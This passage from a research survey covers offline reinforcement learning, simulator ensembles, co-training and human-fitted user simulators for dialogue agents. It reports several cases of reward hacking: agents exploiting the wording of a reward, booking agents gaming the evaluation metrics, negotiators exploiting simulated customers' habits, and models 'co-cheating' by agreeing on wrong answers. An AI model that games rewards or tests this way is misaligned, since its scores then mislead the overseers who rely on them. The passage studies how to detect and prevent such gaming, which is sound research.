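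Snell and colleagues adapted CHAI to the game with its conservative loss, and it also scored −5.57 with the first penalty. A version of conservative Q-learning that took the maximum over every possible token scored −7.32, barely better than imitating the best dialogues. Snell and colleagues also found that the $\Psi$-learning method of Jaques and colleagues was unstable and often produced incomprehensible text. As in the bargaining tests, limiting the choices to plausible language made more difference than the conservative loss.

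These tests used a simulated answerer instead of people. The agent had never practised with it, so it could not have learned to exploit the answerer's habits during training. However, the researchers tried several settings for each method and reported the best one, which gives every method a small advantage. They also showed that an agent can exploit the wording of a reward. Under the stricter penalty, the agent trained with the first penalty scored −8.24, while the agent trained with the stricter one scored −6.57. This means the first agent had learned to avoid the words "yes" and "no" more than uninformative answers. Their study with 41 people covered single Reddit comments, not conversations.

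### Changing the task to fit the recording

An offline agent can also learn from failed conversations without a Q-function, if the developer changes the task so that the recorded conversation counts as a success. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Snell, Yang and colleagues, 2022) did this with AirDialogue, a collection of 402,038 conversations about flight bookings. In the booking task, the customer has 12 requirements and the agent has a table of 30 flights. The agent must book a flight that meets every requirement or say that there is none.

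If a recorded agent booked the wrong flight, the researchers replaced the flight table with one in which that flight was the right answer. They could also replace the tables in successful conversations, so each recording gave them many correct examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on these examples, with an objective that also trained it to predict which flight the agent should recommend.

The customer's messages must not depend on whatever the developer changes. Customers cannot see the flight table, so they would have said the same things with a different one, but changing the flight they wanted would make their recorded messages wrong. Snell and colleagues explain that the method would fail in bargaining because raising the value of an item after the agent received it would credit the agent with skill, when the other side may not have wanted the item. The condition protects the main advantage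 of human recordings, that each reply is a real reaction to what came before it.

The resulting agent succeeded in 88 percent of test conversations, compared with 38 percent for a plain GPT-2 model trained on successful dialogues and 81 percent for AirConcierge, an earlier system that turns the customer's requests into database queries. Without the altered tables, the new agent's success rate fell to 66 percent. Planning, in which the models drafted 32 complete continuations at each turn and chose the most promising, raised the plain model's success rate from 38 to 74 percent but the new agent's only from 88 to 90 percent.

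The customer in these tests was another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on AirDialogue. Earlier systems did better with this customer than in their original tests, sometimes by more than 8 percent. The comparison with AirConcierge is fair because both agents were tested with the same customer. The claim that the agent matched human performance is weaker, because the human success rate of 88 percent came from an earlier study, not from conversations with this customer.

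### Booking agents that nobody talks to

Offline methods for MultiWOZ often leave the conversation partner out of the main test as well as training. The agent reads a recorded conversation and writes the clerk's next message, and the tourist's messages stay the same whatever the agent writes. The *inform rate* is the share of dialogues in which the agent offers a suitable place or service, and the *success rate* is the share in which it also provides everything the tourist asked for. BLEU measures how closely the agent's wording matches the human clerk's.

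Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, tried to work out which messages in a successful booking mattered. Their method, CASPI, trains ten models by imitation on different parts of the data and saves the dialogues they produce during training. It scores each dialogue with a combination of inform rate, success rate and BLEU. A network then learns to assign a reward to every turn, so that the rewards in the higher-scoring dialogue of a pair add up to more. In one train booking, the network assigned 0.06 to asking for the day, 0.13 to proposing a train, 0.23 to making the booking and 0.02 to saying goodbye.

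The agent then imitates the human clerk's messages, but gives more weight to those with a high total reward from that turn on:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,G_t \,\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

Here $G_t$ is the discounted sum of learned rewards from turn $t$ onwards. The formula contains only recorded messages, so it does not take a maximum that would pick out overestimated ones.

The "safe policy improvement" in the title refers to a second part of the method, which limits the agent's KL divergence from the recorded clerks. With high probability, this limit should keep the agent from being much worse than they are. The limit applies to dialogue acts, which the best-scoring version, built on a pretrained model called MinTL, doesn't predict, so that version uses only the weighted imitation.

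| Agent | Training data used | Inform rate | Success rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 100% | 84.9% | 74.9% | 17.9 |
| MinTL with CASPI | 100% | 94.6% | 85.6% | 18.0 |
| MinTL | 5% | 75.5% | 61.0% | 14.0 |
| MinTL with CASPI | 5% | 87.7% | 71.2% | 13.5 |
| DAMD, an older model | 100% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 16.9 |

The version published in 2022 reports the same scores for full training. The gains are large, but CASPI learned its rewards from the same measures that the test uses. Its agents sometimes exploited gaps in those measures. Ramachandran and colleagues describe a "greedy" agent that booked a taxi before it knew the destination or the time, and a "cautious" one that gave long replies with unrequested information to avoid missing a point. They saw this especially in agents trained on little data. These agents were exploiting the score, since no simulated user was involved.

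The agent trained on 5 percent of the data beat the fully trained DAMD on inform and success rates, but human raters found its replies less appropriate. The researchers then had a person compare pairs of replies in 40 dialogues and added these judgements to the reward training. Raters found the new agent's replies about as appropriate as DAMD's, but this check used only three raters and 24 dialogues. Like the main human evaluation, it covered the agent's responses rather than live conversations.

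*GPT-Critic* (Jang, Lee and Kim, 2022) improves the recorded dialogues. A fine-tuned GPT-2 model drafts several replies for each of the clerk's turns, and a Q-function picks the best one to replace the original. The method then fine-tunes GPT-2 on the revised dialogues and repeats the process. Because the agent imitates only whole sentences from a language model, its wording stays close to human language. But the tourist's next message still responds to what the human clerk said. If the new reply asks about the area and the old one asked about the price, the tourist appears to answer the wrong question.

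The standard MultiWOZ test has the same flaw. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that success rates overlook such mismatches and that BLEU correlates poorly with human judgement. It proposes evaluating agents with an offline Q-function instead, taking the lowest of several dropout estimates to keep the evaluation pessimistic. When people talked to the systems in a trial, this measure correlated strongly with their judgements. Comparisons between papers also require caution, because Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, found that researchers had prepared the data and calculated the scores inconsistently.

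*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) applied implicit language Q-learning and two simpler offline methods to three collections of task dialogues. The goal was narrow, since the reward was for replies similar in meaning to the human clerk's. The methods improved on ordinary training by about 5 percent, most clearly where the ordinary model kept asking for the same information. Because the experiment covered only one turn at a time, it did not test whether an agent could steer a whole conversation to a better result.

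### Recordings written by a language model

People wrote the original conversations for all of these datasets, but more recent work often uses a language model to produce some or all of the training data. The method in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023) needs only a description of a task, such as a travel agent finding out what a customer would enjoy. A language model invents conversations between two people doing the task, and an agent learns from them by offline reinforcement learning. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) is a set of eight tasks that includes dialogue tasks such as selling a car. Language models supply both the training conversations and the test partner for these dialogue tasks.

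This training is offline, but the customer's replies still come from a simulated user. Offline methods protect against errors caused by thin data, but they treat the recorded replies as correct. Suppose a language model generates replies in which customers accept a repeated demand nine times out of ten, as in the earlier bargaining example. The Q-function then learns that repeating the demand is worth 7.2 points and compromising is worth 5.7. These estimates are accurate for the simulated customers, so a test on more simulated conversations would confirm them.

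More data can make the result worse. The theory behind conservative Q-learning allows a smaller penalty as the amount of recorded data grows, but in the bargaining example a smaller penalty made the agent repeat its demand more often and earn less from people. With unlimited imagined conversations, the penalty could disappear, and the agent would repeat its demand every time.

A fixed set of imagined conversations does give an agent fewer chances to exploit the simulated customer than live practice with the same language model. An agent that practises live can keep trying unusual messages until it finds one that the customer handles badly. An offline agent can only learn from mistakes already in the data, and a conservative penalty keeps it near the common ones. Developers can also read the conversations before training and remove those with implausible replies.

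*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) stays closer to human data. A language model takes a finished human conversation, such as an attempt to persuade someone to donate to charity, and rewrites it with an approach that might have worked better. The agent then trains offline on both the original and rewritten conversations. The model can see how the person responded to the original message, but it has to predict their reaction to the new one. In a user study, the resulting agents did better than agents trained only on the original conversations. Testing with people can reveal mistakes in the predicted reactions that another language model might share.

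The 2026 negotiation studies by Tabacof and Joglekar and by Liu and colleagues trained agents through live practice with frozen language models instead of on recorded negotiations. The agents could therefore discover tactics that no recorded negotiator had tried, such as the overfitted seller's habit of adding terms while accepting an offer. Conservative offline training would have discouraged that habit if it was rare in the recordings, but it would also have discouraged equally rare tactics that worked.

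## Training against several simulated users, or one that also learns

A developer can change the agent's training partner so that exploits stop working, instead of restricting the agent. One way is to use a *simulator ensemble*, which is several different simulated users, and another is *co-training*, in which the simulated user learns along with the agent. Chawla and colleagues suggested training their negotiators with varied partners, but their training became unstable when the partner was not fixed.

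### Three ways to combine simulators

Suppose a developer has $K$ simulators, $P_1$ to $P_K$. The agent could maximise any of three quantities:

- the *average* return, $\bar J(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i J(\pi, P_i)$
- the *worst case*, $\min_i J(\pi, P_i)$
- the average minus a *disagreement penalty*, $\bar J(\pi) - \lambda\,\sigma(\pi)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns across simulators

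The negotiator from the earlier example earns 8 points if the other side accepts a repeated demand and 6 if it accepts a compromise. The original simulator accepts the demand 90 percent of the time and the compromise 95 percent of the time. Suppose the developer adds a firmer simulator that accepts the demand 40 percent of the time and the compromise 85 percent of the time.

| | Repeat the demand | Compromise |
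|---|---|---|
| Return with the first simulator | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| Return with the second simulator | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Average | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Worst case | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Average minus disagreement ($\lambda = 1$) | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Return with people | 4.0 | 5.4 |

All three rules now favour compromise, which is also better with people. (With two simulators and $\lambda = 1$, the penalised average always equals the worst case.)

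The average rule succeeds narrowly, and only because the second simulator is firmer than people are. If that simulator matched people exactly, repetition would average 5.6 points and compromise 5.55, so the agent would still learn to repeat its demand. The worst-case rule would correctly favor compromise, whose lowest score would be 5.4, compared with 4.0 for repetition.

However, a single bad simulator can change the agent's choice under the worst-case rule. Suppose a third simulator accepts a repeated demand 40 percent of the time but a compromise only 50 percent. The worst cases are then 3.2 for repetition and 3.0 for compromise, so the agent goes back to repeating its demand. Under the other two rules, it would still compromise.

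No rule helps if the simulators share an error. If the second simulator also accepted repeated demands 90 percent of the time, repetition would earn 7.2 points with both, and the disagreement would be zero.

The agent may also learn to tell the simulators apart. If the first one always opens with a stock phrase, the agent can repeat its demand whenever it sees that phrase and compromise otherwise. This averages 6.15 points, more than using either tactic throughout. The agent would then also repeat its demand to people who happen to open with that phrase.

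The average rule is the easiest to apply, because the developer only has to pick a simulator at random for each conversation. Researchers already use disagreement penalties in offline learning with models of physical systems. MOReL (2020) ends a simulated run with a large penalty when its learned models' predictions differ too much, and the related MOPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each reward. The two main ensemble studies on restaurant and travel booking don't use such a penalty.

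### Copies of one simulator

In *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) built an ensemble from a single rule-based simulated tourist for MultiWOZ by training five small neural networks to imitate it. The networks had the same design but started from different random parameters, so they made different mistakes.

The agent practised in two ways. It held complete conversations with the original simulator, and it also held short extra ones that branched off from these. For each branch, the program picked a turn in a finished conversation and let one of the five copies take over the tourist's part for up to five turns. The agent spent about one turn with a copy for every five with the original. Tang and colleagues compared this method, I-SEE, with using only the original simulator and with using the copies for whole conversations. They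 repeated the comparison with three learning algorithms:

| Algorithm | Original only | Copies for whole conversations | Short branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a policy-gradient method | 77.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% |
| DQN, Q-learning with a neural network | 74.4% | 72.1% | 85.2% |
| GDPL, which also learns its reward | 86.5% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Training on whole conversations with the copies lowered the success rate every time. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the copies' errors, which accumulate until the conversation no longer resembles a legitimate one. In one example, an agent trained this way booked the hotel correctly but then offered two trains at the wrong times. With GDPL, the success rate peaked at five copies and was lower with seven or nine, even though the copies' behaviour became more varied as their number grew.

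These results don't show that the ensemble prevents exploitation, because Tang and colleagues tested every agent on the original rule-based simulator. The agents trained with short branches had mostly practised with that simulator. The five copies also learned from it rather than from people, so if it reacts too favourably to some tactic, all five probably will too. The gain may instead come from practice in situations that the original simulator rarely creates.

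### Four simulators for a restaurant agent

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, used simulators that differed more from one another. They added a simulator based on GPT, an early language model, to the six simulated restaurant customers that Shi and colleagues built in 2019. They trained agents with four of the seven and kept the other three for testing.

Their framework, MUST, includes several ways to use the four. The simplest, the *uniform* version, picks one at random for each conversation. The *adaptive* version gives more practice with the customers that the agent serves badly. After 40,000 conversations with equal shares, it tests the agent every 2,000 conversations, using 200 dialogues with each simulator. If $\bar x_j$ is the success rate with simulator $j$, the chance of choosing that simulator becomes

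$$p_j \propto \frac{1}{\hat x_j - \tau \min_i \bar x_i}, \qquad \hat x_j = \bar x_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}$$

Here $t$ counts conversations and $T_j$ counts those with simulator $j$. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.75, widens the differences in how much the agent practices with each simulator. If the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time with one of two simulators and 50 percent with the other, then, ignoring the square root, it has 19 percent of its next conversations with the first and 81 percent with the second. This is a compromise between the average and worst-case rules.

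The researchers borrowed the square-root term from a method for choosing among slot machines, where it leads the player to try machines they have rarely played. In their formula it has the opposite effect, because a rarely used simulator gets a larger $\hat x_j$ and so a smaller share. But after 10,000 conversations with a simulator the term is only about 0.05, so it mainly makes the shares slightly more even.

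The table shows the average success rate with the three held-out simulators and the success rate with people. The merged simulator is a single GPT model trained on dialogues from several simulators and on the human dialogues in MultiWOZ.

| Training partner | Held-out simulators | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 80.7% | 76% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 92.3% | 84% |
| Learned acts, templates | 72.3% | 34% |
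| GPT | 81.8% | 58% |
| Merged simulator | 91.3% | 90% |
| All four, uniform | 93.4% | 92% |
| All four, adaptive | 94.7% | 92% |

In the human test, five unpaid volunteers each held ten conversations with every agent, so each agent had 50. The agent trained with all four simulators succeeded in 46, and the agent trained with the best single simulator in 42. This 8-point lead is only about 1.2 times its standard error. The lead over an average single simulator is much larger, because the four agents trained that way averaged 63 percent. A developer who didn't know which simulator was best would therefore have gained a lot by using all four. But the developer could also have identified the best one, the agenda with retrieved sentences, by testing each agent with the other simulators.

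The human scores also depend heavily on the test. In 2019, Shi and colleagues' agent trained on learned acts with templates solved 78 percent of people's problems, counting a partly solved problem as half. The corresponding agent here succeeded with people 34 percent of the time, under stricter criteria that included recording the customer's request correctly.

The adaptive version learned faster than the uniform one and spent 45 percent of its training with the hardest simulated user, an agenda-based simulator that speaks in retrieved sentences. It finished only 1.3 points ahead on held-out simulators, which is about one standard error, and the two versions did equally well with people.

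The held-out simulators also partly overlapped with those used in training. Two were trained on the same human dialogues as one of the training simulators. The third follows the same agenda as two of the training simulators, and the GPT simulator was trained partly on its dialogues.

Liu and colleagues also trained agents with three simulators, leaving out the agenda-based one that uses retrieved sentences. These agents succeeded with the omitted simulator only 55 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for an agent trained only with the agenda-based simulator that uses templates. Training with three simulators did improve results with other unfamiliar simulators, but none of the three prepared the agents for the omitted simulator's wording.

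Mixing the order of the simulators also matters. In a separate test, the agent finished learning from each simulator before moving on to the next. After training with two agenda-based simulators, it succeeded 93 percent of the time with the one that used retrieved sentences. Its success rate with that simulator fell to 59.5 percent after it trained with the learned-acts simulator, and to 47.5 percent after it trained with the GPT simulator.

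### Simulators that give the typical answer

A developer can create as many simulated customers as they like by changing a language model's prompt, but these customers may all react in similar ways. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) trace poor transfer to *simulator collapse*. The simulator is *mode-collapsed*, meaning it gives its most typical response far too often, so the agent learns a narrow strategy that works on that response.

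For example, suppose 60 percent of the people an agent asks for a donation want facts about the charity and 40 percent want a personal story. A collapsed simulator might play someone who wants facts in 98 percent of conversations. An agent that always gives facts then succeeds in 98 percent of its training conversations but with only 60 percent of people. Asking people which they want could persuade the other 40 percent, but it could raise the success rate in training by at most 2 percentage points, so training does little to reinforce it.

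Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute mode collapse largely to the human ratings used to train language models. Raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences favours typical answers. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the learned reward includes a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$, and otherwise rates two replies equally. Then

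$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If the original model splits its replies 60 to 40 and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the trained model splits them 69 to 31. If $\alpha$ is nine times $\beta$, the split is 98 to 2, the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.1. Sampling at that temperature harmed the service agent of Zeng and colleagues. Here training builds the distortion into the model, so it remains even at a temperature of 1.

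Yu and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, verbalized sampling, changes only the request to the simulator. The program asks the model for several possible next messages from the customer and their probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues describe, and then draws one. A model that would nearly always write the same reply when asked for just one may still be able to list others.

The second, population co-training, trains the agent together with a group of simulators that also learn. The researchers tested both methods on τ²-Bench, on a task of persuading people to donate to charity, and on the cooperation benchmark CooperBench. Compared with training on a single simulator, verbalized sampling improved success with held-out simulators by up to 9 percent and population co-training by up to 14 percent. A human study showed similar gains, and both methods preserved a variety of strategies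 that the single-simulator agents lost.

These are the largest gains, and typical gains are smaller. Population co-training both adds simulators and lets them learn, so the 14 percent gain doesn't show how much each change contributed. Verbalized sampling can only bring out reactions that the model already represents. If a model represents nearly every customer as giving in to a repeated demand, its list of possible replies will contain mostly different ways of giving in.

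### A customer that learns

Wang and colleagues' method, IB-RL, trains the agent with one partner that also learns. The partner can learn to resist an exploit the agent finds, but only if resisting increases its own reward, so the choice of that reward is the main design decision. A partner rewarded for the agent's success will help it succeed, while one rewarded for the agent's failure may become so uncooperative that the agent cannot succeed.

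A partner that maximises its own points doesn't necessarily behave like a person either. Suppose it can get 2 points by accepting a final demand and nothing by refusing. It would accept, although many people would refuse. It would refuse a demand only if doing so might get it a better offer later in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues used two tasks. In Deal or No Deal, each side earns its own points. In the telephone sales task, an agent tries to get permission to add a customer on the messaging app WeChat. The agent's reward depends mainly on the outcome of the call, while the customer's depends on whether another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges the customer's behaviour realistic and decisions reasonable. Both the sales agent and the customer started as models trained to imitate about 50,000 real calls.

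The two roles have separate networks, and their training is separate as well. Both learn by GRPO, which reinforces conversations that score above the average for their scenario. IB-RL calculates this *advantage* separately for each role:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of role $i$'s own rewards. Each role's update changes only the probabilities of the words that role wrote, and a small KL penalty keeps the role near its starting model.

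Two further measures keep the training stable. First, some training rounds use an opponent from a pool of past versions. In the sales task, 70 percent of rounds pair the current agent with the current customer, 20 percent pair the current agent with an older customer, and 10 percent pair the current customer with an older agent. Second, the customer updates half as often as the agent, with a learning rate one tenth as large, so the agent's training partner changes slowly.

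Wang and colleagues tested the trained sales agents on 500 customer profiles, with GPT-5.5 playing the customer, and made three calls for each profile. They mainly report how often at least one of the three calls succeeded. The share of all calls that succeeded follows from their other figures and is much lower. The table shows the agents with 9 billion parameters:

| Training customer | At least one success in three calls | Successful calls |
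|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| Frozen imitation model | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Three frozen models | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Learning customer (IB-RL) | 89.6% | 58.9% |
| Learning customer, shared reward | 38.0% | Not reported |
| Learning customer, joint averages | 78.8% | Not reported |

The two models learned behaviors that raised their shared reward without making the agent better at the sales task. The agent did much worse than the imitation model it started from, and its rate of unsupported claims was 23.9 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for the full method.

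The "joint averages" version kept the two rewards separate but compared each with an average over both roles. This distorts learning because the rewards are on different scales. During training, the sales agent's reward was usually around 0.3 and the customer's between about 0.6 and 0.85. If the joint average is 0.55, training discourages both a sales call that scores 0.2 and a better one that scores 0.4, because both are below the average.

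Without the past opponents and staggered learning, training collapsed after about 25 rounds. The sales agent began to repeat templates, and the researchers stopped the run at round 39 of 90. They removed both measures together, so we don't know whether either alone would have been enough.

The learning customer changed the agent's behaviour. An agent trained with a frozen customer steadily improved with a fixed imitation of the real customers, then levelled off. The IB-RL agent also improved with that imitation at first, but got worse as it adapted to its changing partner. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent wasn't memorising one customer. The decline is also a reason for caution, because the fixed imitation had learned from real calls and the learning customer later moved away from it.

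The only people in the sales evaluation were two annotators, who read 200 transcripts and judged whether the simulated customer had really consented. Each agreed with the recorded outcome 92 percent of the time. This suggests that the program usually counted successes correctly, but it doesn't show that real customers would have consented.

### Co-trained negotiators with other partners

The Deal or No Deal tests show transfer more clearly because a program scores them and the agents played with several partners. For models with 9 billion parameters, the table gives the agreement rate and then the agent's average points out of 10, counting failed games as zero. The average points come from multiplying the agreement rate by the average share of the points in completed deals.

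| Agent | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Training partner | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 79.4% (2.9) | 59.6% (1.9) | 89.7% (6.8) | 56.3% (3.4) |
| Trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.4% (5.2) | 86.4% (5.3) | 86.4% (5.3) | 46.2% (3.0) |
| First IB-RL agent | 94.8% (5.6) | 98.4% (5.7) | 97.4% (5.5) | 71.9% (5.0) |
| Second IB-RL agent | 92.9% (6.3) | 92.7% (5.7) | 97.4% (7.9) | 70.6% (4.9) |

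The agent trained with frozen Qwen transferred poorly, earning 6.8 points with Qwen but only 2.9 with GLM-5.2 and 1.9 with DeepSeek. The agent trained with frozen DeepSeek earned almost as much with GLM-5.2 (5.2 points) as with DeepSeek (5.3). Training with a single frozen partner can therefore be enough for an agent to transfer well to another language model.

Wang and colleagues instead emphasise that the two agents trained with frozen partners reached agreement in 86 to 90 percent of games with those partners, but in only 46 to 56 percent with copies of themselves. This is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because a stubborn agent can do well with many partners and still reach deadlock with a copy of itself, as Chawla and colleagues' agents did. The DeepSeek-trained agent agreed least often with copies of itself, but it did almost as well with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek.

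Both co-trained agents earned more than the other two from each outside partner. They beat the DeepSeek-trained agent by 0.4 to 1.1 points with GLM-5.2 and by about 0.4 with DeepSeek, that agent's own training partner. But the second co-trained agent earned 7.9 points from its training partner and only 5.7 to 6.3 from outsiders. Its agreement rate fell by less than 5 percentage points, so most of the loss came from worse terms. It had apparently learned to get good terms from its particular partner, which the agreement rates alone don't show.

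The results differed for models with 4 billion parameters. The two co-trained agents agreed with each other in only 51.7 percent of games, less often than either agreed with GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. They had not developed useful private conventions, but they reached more deals with both outside models than the agents trained with frozen partners did.

### Why one ensemble helped and another failed

Training with MUST's four simulators produced an agent at least as good as training with the best single one, but Wang and colleagues' sales agent, trained with three frozen simulated customers, was barely better than one trained by imitation. They suggest that training with the other two customers interfered with what the agent was learning from DeepSeek, which gave the highest training rewards. They conclude that variety alone can't replace a partner that gradually adapts.

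The comparison doesn't fully support this. The paper reports that the mixed agent did worse than all three agents trained with a single customer, but it gives a single-customer result for only one of the three models in the mixture, DeepSeek. The other frozen customer in the comparison, the imitation model, wasn't part of the mixture. If GLM-5.2 and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model are poor training customers on their own, the mixed agent may have done no worse than the average of agents trained with each of the three models alone.

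The amount of training may also matter. The sales agent had about 12,000 conversations, or roughly 4,000 with each customer, and had to learn to write its replies word by word. MUST's agents had 100,000 conversations, chose among nine dialogue acts and used templates for their wording. An agent with so few choices has much less to learn before it can serve several different customers.

The mixtures also had different kinds of members. MUST combined hand-written rules with learned models, and one of its simulators was already excellent to train against. The sales mixture was three general-purpose language models, all trained to be helpful. Such models may share the errors that an agent exploits and differ mostly in ways that make learning harder. Neither study tested this explanation. The success of population co-training suggests that several language models can work well together if they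 also learn, although Wang and colleagues didn't try such a group.

Co-training can also make a shared error worse. *False Frontiers* (Khamis, 2026) studies search agents trained without human-written questions. One model writes questions from source documents, a second answers them, and the reward depends partly on whether their answers agree. In what Khamis calls *co-cheating*, the models increasingly agreed on wrong answers over successive rounds, so the training reward rose while accuracy stagnated or fell.

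The most effective remedy was to give the models separate information. Khamis split the documents into two groups and had a model trained only on one group check questions from the other. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced the rate of false agreement from 8.8 to 3.7 percent, while repeated checks by the same model reduced it only to 7.2 percent. A dialogue developer could try something similar by fitting the training customer to half of the human transcripts and a judge of its realism to the other half. This would help with errors that come from particular transcripts, but not those that both models inherited from the same original language model.

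The essay *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* argues that training with partners that have never learned to behave like people teaches a model to cooperate with other models in narrow ways that fail with humans. Adding simulators or letting them learn doesn't supply the missing information about how people behave.

A single frozen simulator can do well if it has first learned from human conversations. *MIMESIS* describes one with 9 billion parameters. Across eight environments, agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer, and this held for all nine unfamiliar user models in the test. GPT-5.5 was also frozen, so the comparison doesn't show whether several simulators, or one that keeps learning, would have done even better.

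## Fitting simulated users to human conversations, and testing agents with people

Developers can fit a simulator to human conversations, which contain evidence of how people behave that extra simulators don't provide. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much current simulators differ from people and whether a more realistic simulator produces a better agent.

### How far simulated customers are from people

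*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. Three people attempted each task. They read the customer's instructions, chatted with the agent while playing the customer, and then filled in a survey.

Each simulator received a score from 0 to 100 on six measures. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives out information, how the customer handles clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. They consist of simple rates, such as the share of messages with polite wording. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the rate for people, the score is

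$$\frac{2\,\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3 percent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Short messages made up 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0 percent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth measure compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute differences in success rate across levels, so that a simulator's errors don't cancel out if it makes hard tasks too easy and easy tasks too hard. The sixth measure compares the model's survey answers with people's answers about the same conversations.

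The average of the six is the *User-Sim Index*. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Communication style was the weakest area, where the best model scored 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

Most general-purpose models made the agent's job too easy when they played the customer. The agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of people but with up to 77.8 percent of simulated customers. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person would just ask for help with a return. When things went badly, people were more likely to blame the agent. GPT-4o suggested another approach in 19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people.

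The models also rated the service too favorably. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 55 percent of the scale higher than people did on human-likeness and 18 percent higher overall, though it slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task.

A low index doesn't necessarily make a simulator bad for training. The covariance formula for the transfer gap shows that only errors related to reward matter, so excessive politeness may be harmless. A high index doesn't guarantee a good simulator either, because the researchers compared the average behaviour of simulated and human users with one ordinary agent, GPT-5.2. An agent in training may try tactics that GPT-5.2 never used, and the index doesn't measure how a simulator would react to them.

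Neither prompting nor fine-tuning closed the gap between simulated users and people. The researchers prompted GPT-5-mini with a description of the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour also scored poorly. UserLM-8B, which was trained on real chats with ChatGPT, scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people. The researchers attributed this to these models' trouble following complex instructions rather than to realistic behaviour.

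### When only the simulator changes

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a more humanlike simulator trains a better assistant by varying only the simulator. Each assistant started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and was trained with GRPO on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Two language models scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward. These judges saw a summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant did not.

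All four simulators in the main comparison used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first was the usual kind, a model instructed to play a user. The second did the same but opened with a message a real person had sent to ChatGPT. The third also varied the user's manner, for example by making some users impatient or careless typists. The fourth used real opening messages too, but Suh and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the human side of about 269,000 recorded conversations.

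They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for the reply. Three language models that had not supplied the training reward judged which items each reply met. An assistant wins when its reply meets more items than the starting model's, and a tie counts as half a win. The last column gives the results with people.

| Training simulator | Checklist items met | Wins against starting model | Preferred by people over starting model |
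|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-playing model | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| With real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| With real openings and varied users | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The fine-tuned simulator was clearly the best to train with. It led the basic role-playing model by 7.9 points on checklist items, although starting with real messages is enough to gain 3 of those points. The largest gains were in creative writing, role play and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

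In the human study, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, picked one and explained their choice. The assistant trained on the role-playing model did no better than its starting model, winning 50.6 percent of comparisons (95 percent interval 46.5 to 54.9). The assistant trained on the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 percent of comparisons against the starting model (54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3 percent against the other trained assistant (53.4 to 61.1).

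This is direct evidence that the choice of simulator affects how people judge the resulting assistant. However, after each choice, the conversation continued from the preferred reply, so each assistant was soon answering a history that the other had partly written. The study therefore measures which next reply people like, not which assistant would have helped them write the better text. It also tested only the weakest role-playing simulator, so some of the difference may come from the real opening messages.

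### Larger simulators and unfamiliar ones

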